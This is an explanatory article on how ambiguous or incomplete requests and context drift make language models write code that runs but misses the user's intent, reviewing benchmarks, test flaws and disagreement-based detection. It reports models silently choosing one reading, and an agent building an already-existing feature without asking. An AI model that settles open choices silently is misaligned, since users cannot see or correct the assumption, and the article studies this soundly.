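# How ambiguous requests, missing details and context drift cause failures when language models turn instructions into programs

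## What happens between a request in plain language and a running program?

A large language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Much of that text is source code, so the models that answer questions in English can also write programs. A user describes in ordinary language what a program should do, and the model produces something a computer can execute, such as a Python function, a query that fetches records from a database, a command for the shell (the text interface through which people run programs and move or delete files), or a call to another software tool. The route from the request to the running code is a language-to-program pipeline.

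A program has to be definite, so when a request leaves something open, the pipeline makes a choice, and the user may learn of it only from what the program does. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". The gap existed before AI, since human programmers also misread their clients, but Lahiri argues that AI widens it because models write code faster than people can review it, and because the code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests whether or not it does what the user wanted. Some developers have also taken up "vibe coding", which Ge, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models*, define as judging a program by watching what it does instead of reading the code line by line. Without that reading, they may miss a wrong assumption they might otherwise have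 noticed.

Security engineers usually use "vulnerability" only for a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Here it also covers failures that can happen without an attacker, when an honest request leads to a program that runs but does the wrong thing.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a shopkeeper has a list of customer numbers, with one entry per order: `[1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5]`. She wants to write to the customers who have ordered exactly once, so she types "Remove duplicates from this list."

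The first loss happens before any software is involved. Her purpose is to send a letter to one-time customers, but she types only four or five words and doesn't mention the letter. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) add that people who write instructions for models leave things out on purpose, because they expect the model to fill the gaps with common sense, as a colleague would. In this case, a colleague who knew about the letter probably would fill them.

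Her words then become part of the context, the full text the model receives on a given call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists what Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, puts before a user's message: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to, the user's standing instructions, and the current directory. Some of this can clarify a vague request. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* points out that folder names and naming conventions hint at what a file is for. But the model has no access to a fact that nobody put in the context, and it may fail to use one that is there, because models recall information less accurately as the context grows, according to Anthropic.

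The model generates a program from the context. Lahiri gives a typical answer to this request, a single line of Python that keeps the first copy of each number and drops the rest. The request can be read in two ways, but the line implements only one and does not record that there was a choice.

The program runs without an error and returns `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`. Customers 2 and 4, who each ordered twice, are on the mailing list. The mistake has done no harm yet if the result is only on a screen, but it is too late to prevent the mailing if the program has already sent the letters.

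In the last step, the shopkeeper glances at the output, sees that no number occurs twice, and is satisfied. To catch the error, she would have to compare the list with what she needed it for, not just with the wording of her request. Only she can do this. As Lahiri puts it, there is no oracle for what a specification should say other than the user.

### From single functions to agents

In function generation, which researchers have studied the longest, the model gets a function's name, its inputs and a short description, and writes the body. It writes database queries in much the same way, but the user often sees only the resulting number or table, never the query. Shell commands act directly on files, so if the model misreads the request, the command can destroy data before anyone catches the mistake.

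A coding agent, which combines all of these, is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. As Bolin describes the loop, the agent software assembles the context and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the output to the context and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message. The final message may be a report that the work is done or a question for the user. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that their designs differed greatly, with anywhere from 0 to 37 tools. Still, every agent that let the model act on its own gave it ways to read, search, edit and execute code.

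The loop changes the problem in two ways. An agent decides many small open points during one task, and later steps build on those decisions. The context also grows with every tool result. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Codex therefore compacts a long history, replacing it with a shorter version once it passes a threshold.

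### Ambiguity, underspecification and contradiction

A reading is one way of understanding a request that leads to a definite program behaviour. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, use readings to define ambiguity. A request R is ambiguous for code generation when it has two plausible readings, I and I′, and there is some input x on which their programs differ:

$$F_I(x) \neq F_{I'}(x)$$

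Here F_I(x) is the output that reading I requires for input x. The definition excludes vagueness that does not affect the output. For example, "sort the list" does not say which sorting method to use, but every correct method returns the same list. The difficulty is in deciding which readings are "plausible", because there is no mechanical test for that.

The request "remove duplicates" is ambiguous. Given `[1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5]`, a program that deletes every number occurring more than once returns `[1, 3, 5]`, while a program that keeps one copy of each number returns `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`. The two programs return the same result for any list without repeats, such as `[3, 1, 2]`, so a user who tests the program on such a list may see nothing wrong.

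Yang, Hu and colleagues sort ambiguities by where in the language they arise. The duplicates example is semantic, because each word is clear enough but the phrase has two meanings. In a lexical ambiguity, a single word has several senses. Their example asks for the strings that "contain given pattern". If a pattern is a literal piece of text, then searching "aaa", "aa", "a" and "b" for `a*` finds nothing, because none of them contains an asterisk. If it is a regular expression, a small notation for describing sets of strings, then `a*` means "any number of a's". The paper lists three matches for this reading, but Python's search function would match all four strings, since "any number" includes zero. A syntactic ambiguity comes from the grammar. In "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", the word "it" may refer to the sorted list or the original list, so `[4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5,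 1]` becomes either `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` or `[4, 3, 1, 2, 5]`. The word "unique" also has the same ambiguity as the duplicates example.

Yang, Shi and colleagues define underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. An example from Yang, Hu and colleagues is "Given a positive integer n, return the product of the digits." For 3526, multiplying all the digits gives 180, but a user who wanted only the odd digits multiplied would expect 15, and nothing in the sentence indicates that. The odd-digit version is hardly a plausible reading of the sentence, which is a good reason to separate omissions from ambiguities, although Yang, Hu and colleagues count omissions as a fourth type of ambiguity, "vagueness".

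An omission does no harm when the model happens to fill it as the user would have. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested this on three writing tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) with GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Their success varied about twice as much from one prompt to another as it did with stated requirements.

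A contradictory request makes demands that no single program can meet, so any program the model writes must ignore or change at least one of them. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) shows the effects of incomplete, contradictory and ambiguous requests on one task, a function for the volume of a triangular prism. When the description omitted the word "triangular", the model wrote a function that expected the area of the base as an input. When the description asked for both code output and a textual formula, the function returned both, although the task allowed only one output. When the description called the prism a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", the model computed the area of a triangle and ignored the stretching.

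Papers use the term "underspecified" differently. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, call a request underspecified when it is ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Their formal model is still useful. A request d has a set of feasible programs, one of which is the intended program P*, but the text of d does not determine which one.

### Why the compiler does not object

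A compiler translates source code into a form that the machine can run and checks that the code follows the rules of the programming language. A type checker confirms that each part of the program gets the kind of data it needs, for instance that a function which needs a list of integers gets one. Both versions of "remove duplicates" take a list of integers and return a list of integers, and both pass these checks because neither tool has the request as an input.

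These tools catch many errors. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) cites a finding that about 94% of compilation errors in generated TypeScript, a typed variant of JavaScript, violate the type system, and only 6% are plain syntax errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) enforced the type rules while the model was writing, and compilation errors fell by 75.3% on one set of problems and 52.1% on another. Functional correctness, measured separately with tests, also improved in that study. But when *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* repeated the comparison, unconstrained models produced significantly more correct programs than type-constrained ones. A program that compiles can still be wrong. Larbi and colleagues use the term "logical errors" for programs that run and return output in the proper format but behave incorrectly,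 and a misread request typically leads to this kind of error.

### Tests as a stand-in for the user

Researchers need a record of what the user wanted to measure whether models write correct programs, and in practice they use a set of tests. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made this the standard with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They rejected the older method of comparing the program's text with a reference solution because programs with very different text can behave identically.

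Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. To estimate it they generate n programs per problem (200 in their experiments), count the number c that pass, and average this quantity over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn at random from the n all fail. If 3 programs out of 10 pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is about 0.92. The 2021 Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples.

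For an ambiguous request, a high pass@k can make a model look better than it is. Suppose half of its programs follow the intended reading and half follow the other. Then pass@1 is 0.5 and pass@10 is above 0.99, but only because the tests pick out the right program afterwards. The shopkeeper has no such tests, so pass@1 is the score that applies to her.

Tests also record the intention imperfectly. Some accept wrong programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, and almost all measured pass rates dropped, by up to 28.9% at k = 100. Other tests check for behavior that the request never mentioned. When Richter and Papadakis asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the maximum of a list that mixes integers, decimal numbers and strings, it consistently returned the largest number, whether integer or decimal. The benchmark's tests required the largest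 integer, which the description did not specify.

The same problem affects benchmarks for agents. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, and an agent's fix counts only if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required particular implementation details, in one case a function name that appeared nowhere in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. The audited problems were chosen because they were hard to pass, so these percentages are a poor guide to the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the benchmark's successor, SWE-bench Pro, are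 broken. In one of them, the prompt shows a single leading space but the tests require two.

Passing such tests is no guarantee of acceptance either. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the original projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. About half of those that had passed the automated tests would not have gone into the project, as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* summarises the result. Misread intentions explain only part of that, since maintainers could also object to code quality, and they accepted just 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged. (Formal specifications, which state the required behaviour for every possible input, are the more ambitious alternative to tests.)

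### Context drift

Failures can also begin later, even when the first request was clear. Context drift is a growing departure from what the user asked for, as information in the context gets lost, diluted or distorted over many turns or steps. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) stress in *Drift No More?* that drift unfolds over time, so a test of single answers will miss it. At each turn, they measure the distance between the model's probabilities for the next words and those of a reference model that is given the original goal. In their experiments, which used fairly small models and short conversations, the distance levelled off instead of growing without limit.

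A rough way to tell drift from ambiguity is to give the model the original request again in an empty context. If the program is still wrong, the fault was in the request or the model's reading of it, whereas a correct program suggests that information was lost during the original conversation. In a third case, distinct from both, the user revises the request but the abandoned version still influences the result. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this "intent drift".

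The two problems can make each other worse. The shopkeeper might notice customer 2 on her list and explain that she meant people with exactly one order. From then on, the correct program depends on that one remark in a growing conversation history. If a later summary keeps "remove duplicates" but omits the remark, the agent faces the original ambiguity again, while the shopkeeper believes she has already cleared it up.

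## How much correctness is lost when a request is ambiguous or incomplete?

Part of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose that 70% of the people who type "remove duplicates from this list" want one copy of each number, and the other 30%, like the shopkeeper, want only the numbers that occur once. A model that receives nothing but those words can't tell the two groups apart. If it always writes the majority's program, it is right 70% of the time, and a more capable model would do no better. Varying the answer makes things worse: a model that wrote each program as often as users want it would be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. For a request R, the highest possible success rate of a single unaided answer is

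$$\max_I P(I \mid R)$$

where P(I | R) is the share of users who mean reading I when they write R. Only more information, from the rest of the context or from a question to the user, can raise it.

Benchmarks for ambiguous requests have such a ceiling too, and nobody knows how high it is. Researchers usually take a clear programming task, rewrite its description to be ambiguous or incomplete, and keep the original tests. "Return the product of the digits", one of the examples above, began as a HumanEval problem about the odd digits, so a model that multiplies all the digits fails. A drop in the pass rate therefore reflects both the information removed by the rewriting and mistakes that a better reader would have avoided. Separating the two would require surveying how people understand each rewritten description, which the studies below did not do.

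### The Orchid benchmark

The largest of these benchmarks is Orchid, which Yang, Hu and colleagues built from 1,304 Python tasks. They took 164 from HumanEval+, which adds tests to HumanEval, and 1,140 from BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely more on software libraries. Each task has four rewritten descriptions, one for each type of ambiguity (lexical, syntactic, semantic and vagueness), for a total of 5,216 variants.

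DeepSeek-V3 wrote the variants in three roles. The first introduced an ambiguity of the required type. The second checked that the wording was natural, that the type was right and that the ambiguity would change the program, and sent failures back for up to five attempts. The third wrote out the possible readings. Human experts then inspected all 1,312 variants of 328 tasks (the HumanEval+ tasks and the first 164 from BigCodeBench) and revised them where necessary. This took more than 246 hours, or about 11 minutes per variant. The experts did not inspect the other 3,904 variants individually.

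Six models, released between March 2023 and January 2025, wrote five programs for each description. Pass@1 fell by 7.22 percentage points on average, about 16% of the original score. The drop differed greatly between models, as the results on the hand-checked BigCodeBench tasks show.

| Model | Pass@1, original (%) | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Vagueness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
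| GPT-4 | 45.2 | −29.1 | −28.7 | −30.1 | −29.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.1 | −8.8 | −0.4 | −6.0 | −4.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 42.8 | −3.2 | +1.7 | −7.6 | +0.1 |
| Claude-3.5 | 41.2 | −6.7 | +0.2 | −4.0 | −3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.9 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −10.1 | −2.3 |
| CodeLlama | 6.2 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −0.5 |

GPT-4 lost almost two thirds of its score, and on the remaining BigCodeBench tasks it lost another 27 to 32 points under every type of ambiguity. Ambiguity alone is a poor explanation for this. All six models were given the same descriptions and evaluated with the same tests, so if the rewriting had removed information that the tests required, it would have capped every model's score at the same level. The type of ambiguity also made almost no difference to GPT-4 here, whereas on the HumanEval tasks its losses ranged from 3.7 to 12.6 points depending on the type. If GPT-4 had interpreted the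 request differently across attempts, at least one of five programs should often have passed the tests, but its pass@5 also fell by about 30 points.

GPT-4's loss was the same size whatever the wording, which looks more like a technical fault, such as a change in the format of its answers that made the programs fail to load, but this is a guess. GPT-4 may instead have settled firmly on wrong readings, though it would have had to do so equally often for all four types. Yang, Hu and colleagues interpret the drop as a weakness that ordinary benchmarks miss, and they don't break GPT-4's failures down by cause. Claude-3.5 has a similar outlier, a loss of 31.1 points under syntactic ambiguity on the HumanEval tasks, where no other model lost more than 3.8.

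GPT-4's eight outlying results on BigCodeBench raise the headline figure. They contribute about 45% of the total loss, and the other 64 results show an average loss of about 4.4 points. They also provide most of the evidence for the paper's claim that highly advanced models lose the most correctness. DeepSeek-R1, the newest of the six models, lost between 1.1 and 4.4 points on the HumanEval tasks.

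### Disagreement and recognition

Ambiguity also made the models less consistent. Yang, Hu and colleagues measured how often two programs that a model wrote for the same description gave different results on at least one test. On the HumanEval tasks, ambiguity raised this conflict rate from 14.1% to 28.3% for GPT-4 and from 5.7% to 22.1% for Qwen-2.5-Coder. They suggest that developers generate several programs and treat disagreement as a sign that the request needs clarifying.

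Disagreement between programs is a better sign of ambiguity when the programs come from one model than when they come from different models. Programs from different models disagreed on 51.0% of pairs even for the clear BigCodeBench descriptions, because an ordinary bug in one program also counts as a disagreement. The figure for the ambiguous descriptions was 57.3%. Agreement doesn't prove that the request was clear either, since a model may write the same wrong program every time, an effect that Richter and Papadakis call semantic collapse.

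Asking the models directly whether a description was ambiguous was even less useful. Only about 50% of the descriptions they flagged were ambiguous. A model that flagged everything would have had the same precision, because half of the descriptions in the test were ambiguous. Claude-3.5, for example, caught every semantically ambiguous description in the hand-checked BigCodeBench tasks, but its precision of 50.3% implies that it also flagged about 162 of the 164 clear ones.

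Some of those false alarms may have been justified. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, cite a SpecFix project finding that 43.58% of benchmark descriptions contain ambiguity worth repairing. Still, a warning is of little use unless it identifies the problem. Claude-3.5 flagged 98% of the syntactically ambiguous descriptions in the same BigCodeBench tasks, but it identified the ambiguous phrase or offered plausible readings in only 25%. GPT-4 graded these answers and agreed with human judgement on 96% of a sample of 50.

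### Larger losses from cruder defects

*When Prompts Go Wrong* reports much bigger drops. Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 write incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory versions of the problems in HumanEval and in MBPP, a set of 974 beginner-level Python tasks. Five researchers reviewed the rewritten descriptions, rated 85% of them as natural and found the intended defect in 93%. The team corrected the rest by hand. Seven models then wrote one program for each description.

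On HumanEval, the models' average score fell by 22 points when descriptions were incomplete, 27 when they were ambiguous and 61 when they were contradictory. On MBPP, the drops were about 18, 17 and 25 points. The best model on HumanEval, Qwen2.5-32B, fell from 86.0% to 61.1%, 56.1% and 8.5%, respectively. Few of these failures would have produced an error message. GPT-4's programs ran without errors at least 98% of the time whether the HumanEval descriptions were clear, incomplete or ambiguous, but the share that ran and failed a test rose from 24% for clear descriptions to 54% for incomplete ones and 65% for ambiguous ones.

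The scores for contradictory descriptions should be interpreted separately, because only programs that ignore the added demand can pass the original tests. A score near zero mostly shows that the models took the new demand into account, at least partly. They should have objected to the contradiction, but the tests could not give credit for that.

Both studies tested GPT-4 on HumanEval problems, and its scores before ambiguity was introduced were similar, at 72.7% in Orchid and 73.8% in Larbi and colleagues' experiment. Ambiguity lowered the score by 4 to 13 points in Orchid and by 39 points in Larbi and colleagues' experiment. Different versions of GPT-4 and different tests may explain some of this gap, but most of it is probably due to how the problem descriptions were rewritten. Larbi and colleagues' description of a prism as "a three-sided form stretched across a distance" is much stranger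 than anything in Orchid's published examples. Models were also somewhat better at spotting the defects in Larbi and colleagues' descriptions, as one would expect if those defects were cruder. The best model scored 0.47 at telling clear HumanEval descriptions from unclear ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentage lost to ambiguity is therefore hard to interpret without seeing the descriptions that produced it.

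Larbi and colleagues also raise the possibility that the models had seen some of the original problems in training. A model that has memorised a solution may fail to retrieve it when the wording changes, even if the new wording is clear enough, and this failure would look like a loss from ambiguity.

### When less detail does no harm

In April 2026, Akli and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *When Prompts Go Wrong*, repeated the exercise with a second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from programming contests. Its problems are more detailed than HumanEval's short descriptions. Each has a full explanation, the permitted range of each value, the input and output formats, and several worked examples. The researchers altered each prompt in three ways: they removed one requirement, replaced precise words with vaguer ones, or added typing and formatting errors. They tested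 ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

Removing a requirement lowered pass@1 by 11.8 points on HumanEval and by 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Making the wording vaguer lowered it by 7.1 points on HumanEval and by 0.2 on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench drop from vaguer wording was small because losses and gains nearly cancelled out. On average, 43 problems per model went from pass to fail, and 41 went from fail to pass.

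The researchers identified 47 problems that at least two models solved only after the change and that no model stopped solving. They attribute the earlier failures to misleading cues in the original prompts. In one problem, a traveller must visit every city in a road network by the shortest route. The right answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path through the network, but the model subtracted the longest single road and got 14 instead of 11. After the researchers deleted the line that limited each road's length to 10⁹, the model used the correct method. They say the limit, together with a note about overflow in an example, had steered the model toward a memorised shortcut. In another problem, about exchanging currencies, changing "currency" to "resource" was enough to make the model process the exchanges in the right order.

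They also classified 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 did better after a requirement was removed. In 39% of them, the algorithm had already been correct, but the deleted line had apparently led the model to read its input in the wrong format. In 35%, a stated limit had led the model to choose the wrong algorithm, and in 17% a stated limit had led it to add a buggy optimisation.

The count of 47 is weak evidence for these explanations, though they are plausible. Any change to a prompt can turn a borderline pass into a failure, or a failure into a pass. The study's totals imply that formatting errors, which remove no requirement and suggest no new algorithm, turned 296 failures into passes across the ten models. Removing a requirement did so 294 times. If each model's gains and losses had been spread at random across the 1,055 problems, about 65 problems would have met the condition that 47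 met. Akli and colleagues present their study as a source of hypotheses to test in controlled experiments.

The finding that rich prompts can make up for a missing detail is better supported, and one of their examples shows how. A "k-avoiding" array is an array of distinct positive integers in which no two different elements add up to k. The task is to find the smallest possible sum of such an array with n elements. One altered prompt omits "distinct positive", so the task as written has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum arbitrarily low. But the prompt still gives the answer for n = 5 and k = 4 as 18, the sum of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Both missing words can be inferred from this example, since five ones would add up to only 5 and negative numbers would allow even lower sums. The shopkeeper could have supplied the missing detail in the same way, by adding that `[1, 2, 2, 3]`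 should become `[1, 3]`.

It is less clear how much of the difference between the benchmarks comes from worked examples. HumanEval prompts contain examples too, and the altered versions kept at least some of them, yet scores still fell. LiveCodeBench is also harder, so the models have fewer correct answers to lose. GPT-5 mini scored 96.3% on HumanEval and 52.5% on LiveCodeBench. When a requirement was missing, it lost about 10% of its HumanEval score and 8% of its LiveCodeBench score, so the contrast nearly disappears for this model. Deleting the examples from the LiveCodeBench prompts would test their effect directly. Akli and colleagues instead examined the models' attention, the internal weights that control how much each part of the text contributes to the output, and found that 30–50% of it fell on the format descriptions and examples.

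Syme (2025), in *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?*, argues more generally that much of what people call ambiguity is useful generality, and that the skill often lies in specifying less. The paper compares programming in ordinary language to constraint programming, in which the programmer states conditions and the computer looks for any solution that meets them. The argument holds where the user would accept any of the resulting programs. Someone who asks for "a simple page with our opening hours" may be glad not to choose the font. The ceiling on guessing then disappears, because every reading is right. Benchmarks with fixed tests don't measure this benefit, because they count only one behaviour as correct. But the shopkeeper's sentence is just as open as the one about opening hours, and nothing in its wording shows that she cares which program she gets.

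### Defects that nobody planted

Researchers deliberately introduced all the defects discussed so far, and the gaps in real requests may be of a different kind. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated only the problem or the wanted feature, at most adding incidental context such as a link. Only 7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were that sparse.

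They then cut 381 of those benchmark problems down to match. Seven models, working as agents with access to the project's code, scored 6.4 points lower on average, about 14% of their original scores. The relative loss is close to Orchid's, but the tasks and models differ too much for the similarity to mean much. The agents took slightly more steps on the sparse requests, so they may have searched the code for the missing details, but they didn't find enough of them.

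Kim and colleagues also removed one kind of information at a time, using four of the models. For bug reports, removing the statement of the desired behaviour lowered scores by 8.0 points. A report such as "This crashes on an empty list" doesn't specify whether the function should return zero, return nothing or display a message, and the code may not settle it. Steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's system made no measurable difference, and neither did a casual tone. For new features, removing the reason for wanting the feature had the largest effect, lowering scores by 3.4 points on average, although the effect was clear for only one of the four models. The pattern of omissions in this study is natural, but the wording is partly artificial because GPT-5.4 sorted and rephrased the original reports.

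Prompts that experts wrote and reviewed also have gaps. *TestJack*, an October 2026 audit of coding benchmarks, examined DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks. It counted a prompt as underspecified if the prompt omitted a requirement that the reference solution met and most otherwise successful models skipped, and 29 of the 113 prompts qualified. In two that the audit studied closely, every AI solution passed the official tests but failed a new test that the reference solution passed. Each prompt had two coherent readings, and all the models had chosen the one that the reference solution did not follow. A benchmark like this can show no loss of correctness because its tests don't check the behavior on which the two readings differ.

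Another way to avoid planted defects is to let people write their own requests. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) gave 72 people with training in software requirements a loosely worded task, either suggesting free meeting times or checking whether resources could cover a set of requests. All of them used ChatGPT-4o, which was already an old model. Some wrote prompts without a template, and their programs failed an average of 21.5 out of 33 hidden tests. Others first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and assumptions, which reduced failures by only 8.7%, to 19.7. The last group also wrote down what must always be true, what must never happen, what to do in unusual cases and how to choose between equally good results. Their programs failed an average of 11.4 tests, 47.2% fewer than with no template.

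Participants in the last group worked out the rules behind the hidden tests without being told them, because they were plausible rules for meetings and resources. So roughly half of the original failures came from details that a careful person could fill in from common sense. The size of the effect is uncertain, however. The simple comparison between groups was highly significant, but in a model that adjusted for the task, the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The template's headings also resembled the categories of the hidden tests, which may have helped participants.

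Participants with better results were less confident in them. Those who wrote no specification overestimated their pass rate by about 23 points, while those with the longest template underestimated theirs by about 22. People who had left details out also had less reason to suspect that the program had got them wrong.

### Models of late 2026

Most of these losses were measured on models that are one to three years old, and even Kim and colleagues left out the strongest systems available in August 2026. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tests the newest models on ambiguous tasks from its users' real sessions. Gemini 4 Neon leads its CursorBench 4.1 with 65.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 61.3%. According to Epoch AI, the tasks range from finding bugs to planning and code review. The leaderboard has no scores for clear versions of the same tasks, so it is impossible to tell how many failures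 are due to ambiguity and how many to difficulty.

*sudo L7* (2026), a November benchmark of whether coding agents can act like senior engineers, has the same limitation. Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts, 20 points more than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 13 of the 19 models passed less than 19%. Its tasks do test whether an agent recognises that a request needs a second look. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 built a system for splitting donations, with 267 passing tests, even though the software already had that feature. The better response would have been to point this out and ask what the user needed.

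## Why do models settle on one reading without saying so?

A model picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same request can produce different programs. On average, these programs are more likely to behave differently when the request has several readings, as Orchid's conflict rates suggest, but this pattern fails for a large share of individual requests. A coding tool could use the pattern by writing ten programs in the background and consulting the user only if the programs behave differently. ClarifyGPT, which asks clarifying questions, and SpecFix, which repairs unclear descriptions, both rely on it.

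### Grouping programs by what they do

Semantic clustering groups programs by their behaviour instead of their text. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a simple version. A tool samples K programs for one request and runs all of them on the same inputs, x₁ to x_N. For each program π it records the outcomes in order, including the type of error if the program crashes. This list is the program's execution signature:

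$$\sigma(\pi) = (o_1(\pi), \dots, o_N(\pi))$$

Programs with identical signatures form a cluster, and each cluster's share of the K programs estimates how likely the model is to produce that cluster's behaviour.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for "Remove duplicates from this list." Seven keep one copy of each number, and three delete every number that occurs more than once. On the shopkeeper's list, the programs form two clusters, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. If the only input were a list without repeats, all ten would form a single cluster, because clustering can detect only differences that change the output on the inputs used.

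Some tools then reduce the clusters to one number, the semantic entropy, where p_i is the share of cluster i:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is about 0.88 for the seven-to-three split and 0 when all the programs behave alike. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) treats zero entropy as high confidence in the answer, and its system returns no answer when the entropy exceeds a threshold.

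### Disagreement proves an error, but agreement proves little

There is a sound argument behind half of this. If two programs return different outputs for the same input, at most one of them can be what the user wanted. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn the argument into an inequality. Let I be the probability that two independently sampled programs disagree on a random input, and let E be the probability that one sampled program gives the wrong output on such an input. Then

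$$I \leq 2E$$

because every disagreement requires an error in at least one of the two programs. If two programs disagree 20% of the time, the error rate must be at least 10%.

The inequality gives no upper limit on the error. A model that always writes the same wrong program has I = 0, and E can be as high as 1.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on HumanEval and MBPP. They sampled ten programs per task and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement between the programs' outputs exposed 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model made errors and 66% of those on HumanEval. On MBPP tasks where all the programs agreed, the average error rate was still 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks. Sampling more programs exposed more of the tasks with errors but took more compute. With GPT-4o, two programs exposed 40% of the MBPP tasks on which it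 made errors, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%.

These benchmarks are supposed to be clear, so many of the missed errors may be ordinary bugs that a model repeats. The result doesn't show how well the alarm works when the request is unclear.

### Ten programs, one behaviour

Richter and Papadakis addressed that in July 2026. For a request d, they sample k programs and count the different behaviours among them. If S_k(d) is the set of those behaviours, semantic collapse means that

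$$|S_k(d)| = 1$$

The collapse is detrimental if none of the k programs passes the tests that represent the intended program P*. Collapse onto the intended reading is harmless and usually welcome.

Their example about the maximum of a mixed list shows the harmful kind. The benchmark required the largest integer, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for the largest number every time, so a tool that relies on disagreement between answers would have reported nothing. Most readers would probably have made the same choice. "Detrimental" therefore means only that the model's reading differed from what this user wanted, even if that reading was reasonable.

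Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B on Larbi and colleagues' ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of MBPP tasks, and on altered HumanEval and LiveCodeBench tasks from Akli and colleagues. They used the original benchmarks' tests and generated ten programs per task by default.

On average, the altered descriptions made two programs 2.79 times as likely to differ on a random input, a probability Valentin and colleagues call I. But the extra disagreement was concentrated in some tasks. In 50% to 73% of the altered MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of defect, all ten programs still behaved alike. Detrimental collapse affected 23% to 55% of the altered MBPP tasks, compared with roughly a tenth of the original ones.

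For GPT-4.1 mini, dividing the study's rate of detrimental collapse by its rate of collapse gives the probability that ten programs are wrong when they agree.

| Altered tasks | One program fails (%) | All ten agree (%) | All ten agree and fail (%) | Failure rate when all ten agree (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP, ambiguous | 64 | 50.3 | 23.0 | 46 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 67 | 56.1 | 32.3 | 58 |
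| MBPP, contradictory | 89 | 57.1 | 49.7 | 87 |
| HumanEval | 29 | 76.2 | 11.0 | 14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75 | 53.3 | 31.9 | 60 |

Agreement is some evidence of success. When there is agreement on ambiguous MBPP tasks, the chance of failure falls from 64% to 46%, which is still far too high to skip checking the program. Agreement is almost no evidence of success on contradictory tasks, but those figures exaggerate the problem because the original tests can only accept programs that ignore the added demand.

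The LiveCodeBench results need a different explanation. Altering the benchmark's descriptions barely changed the rate of detrimental collapse, which was 0.92 to 1.00 times the original. This fits Akli and colleagues' finding that its long prompts compensate for a missing detail. Detrimental collapse was already common on the original problems, at 18% to 32%. Most of it probably reflects the difficulty of the problems, since a model can make the same mistake ten times on a hard problem even when the description is clear.

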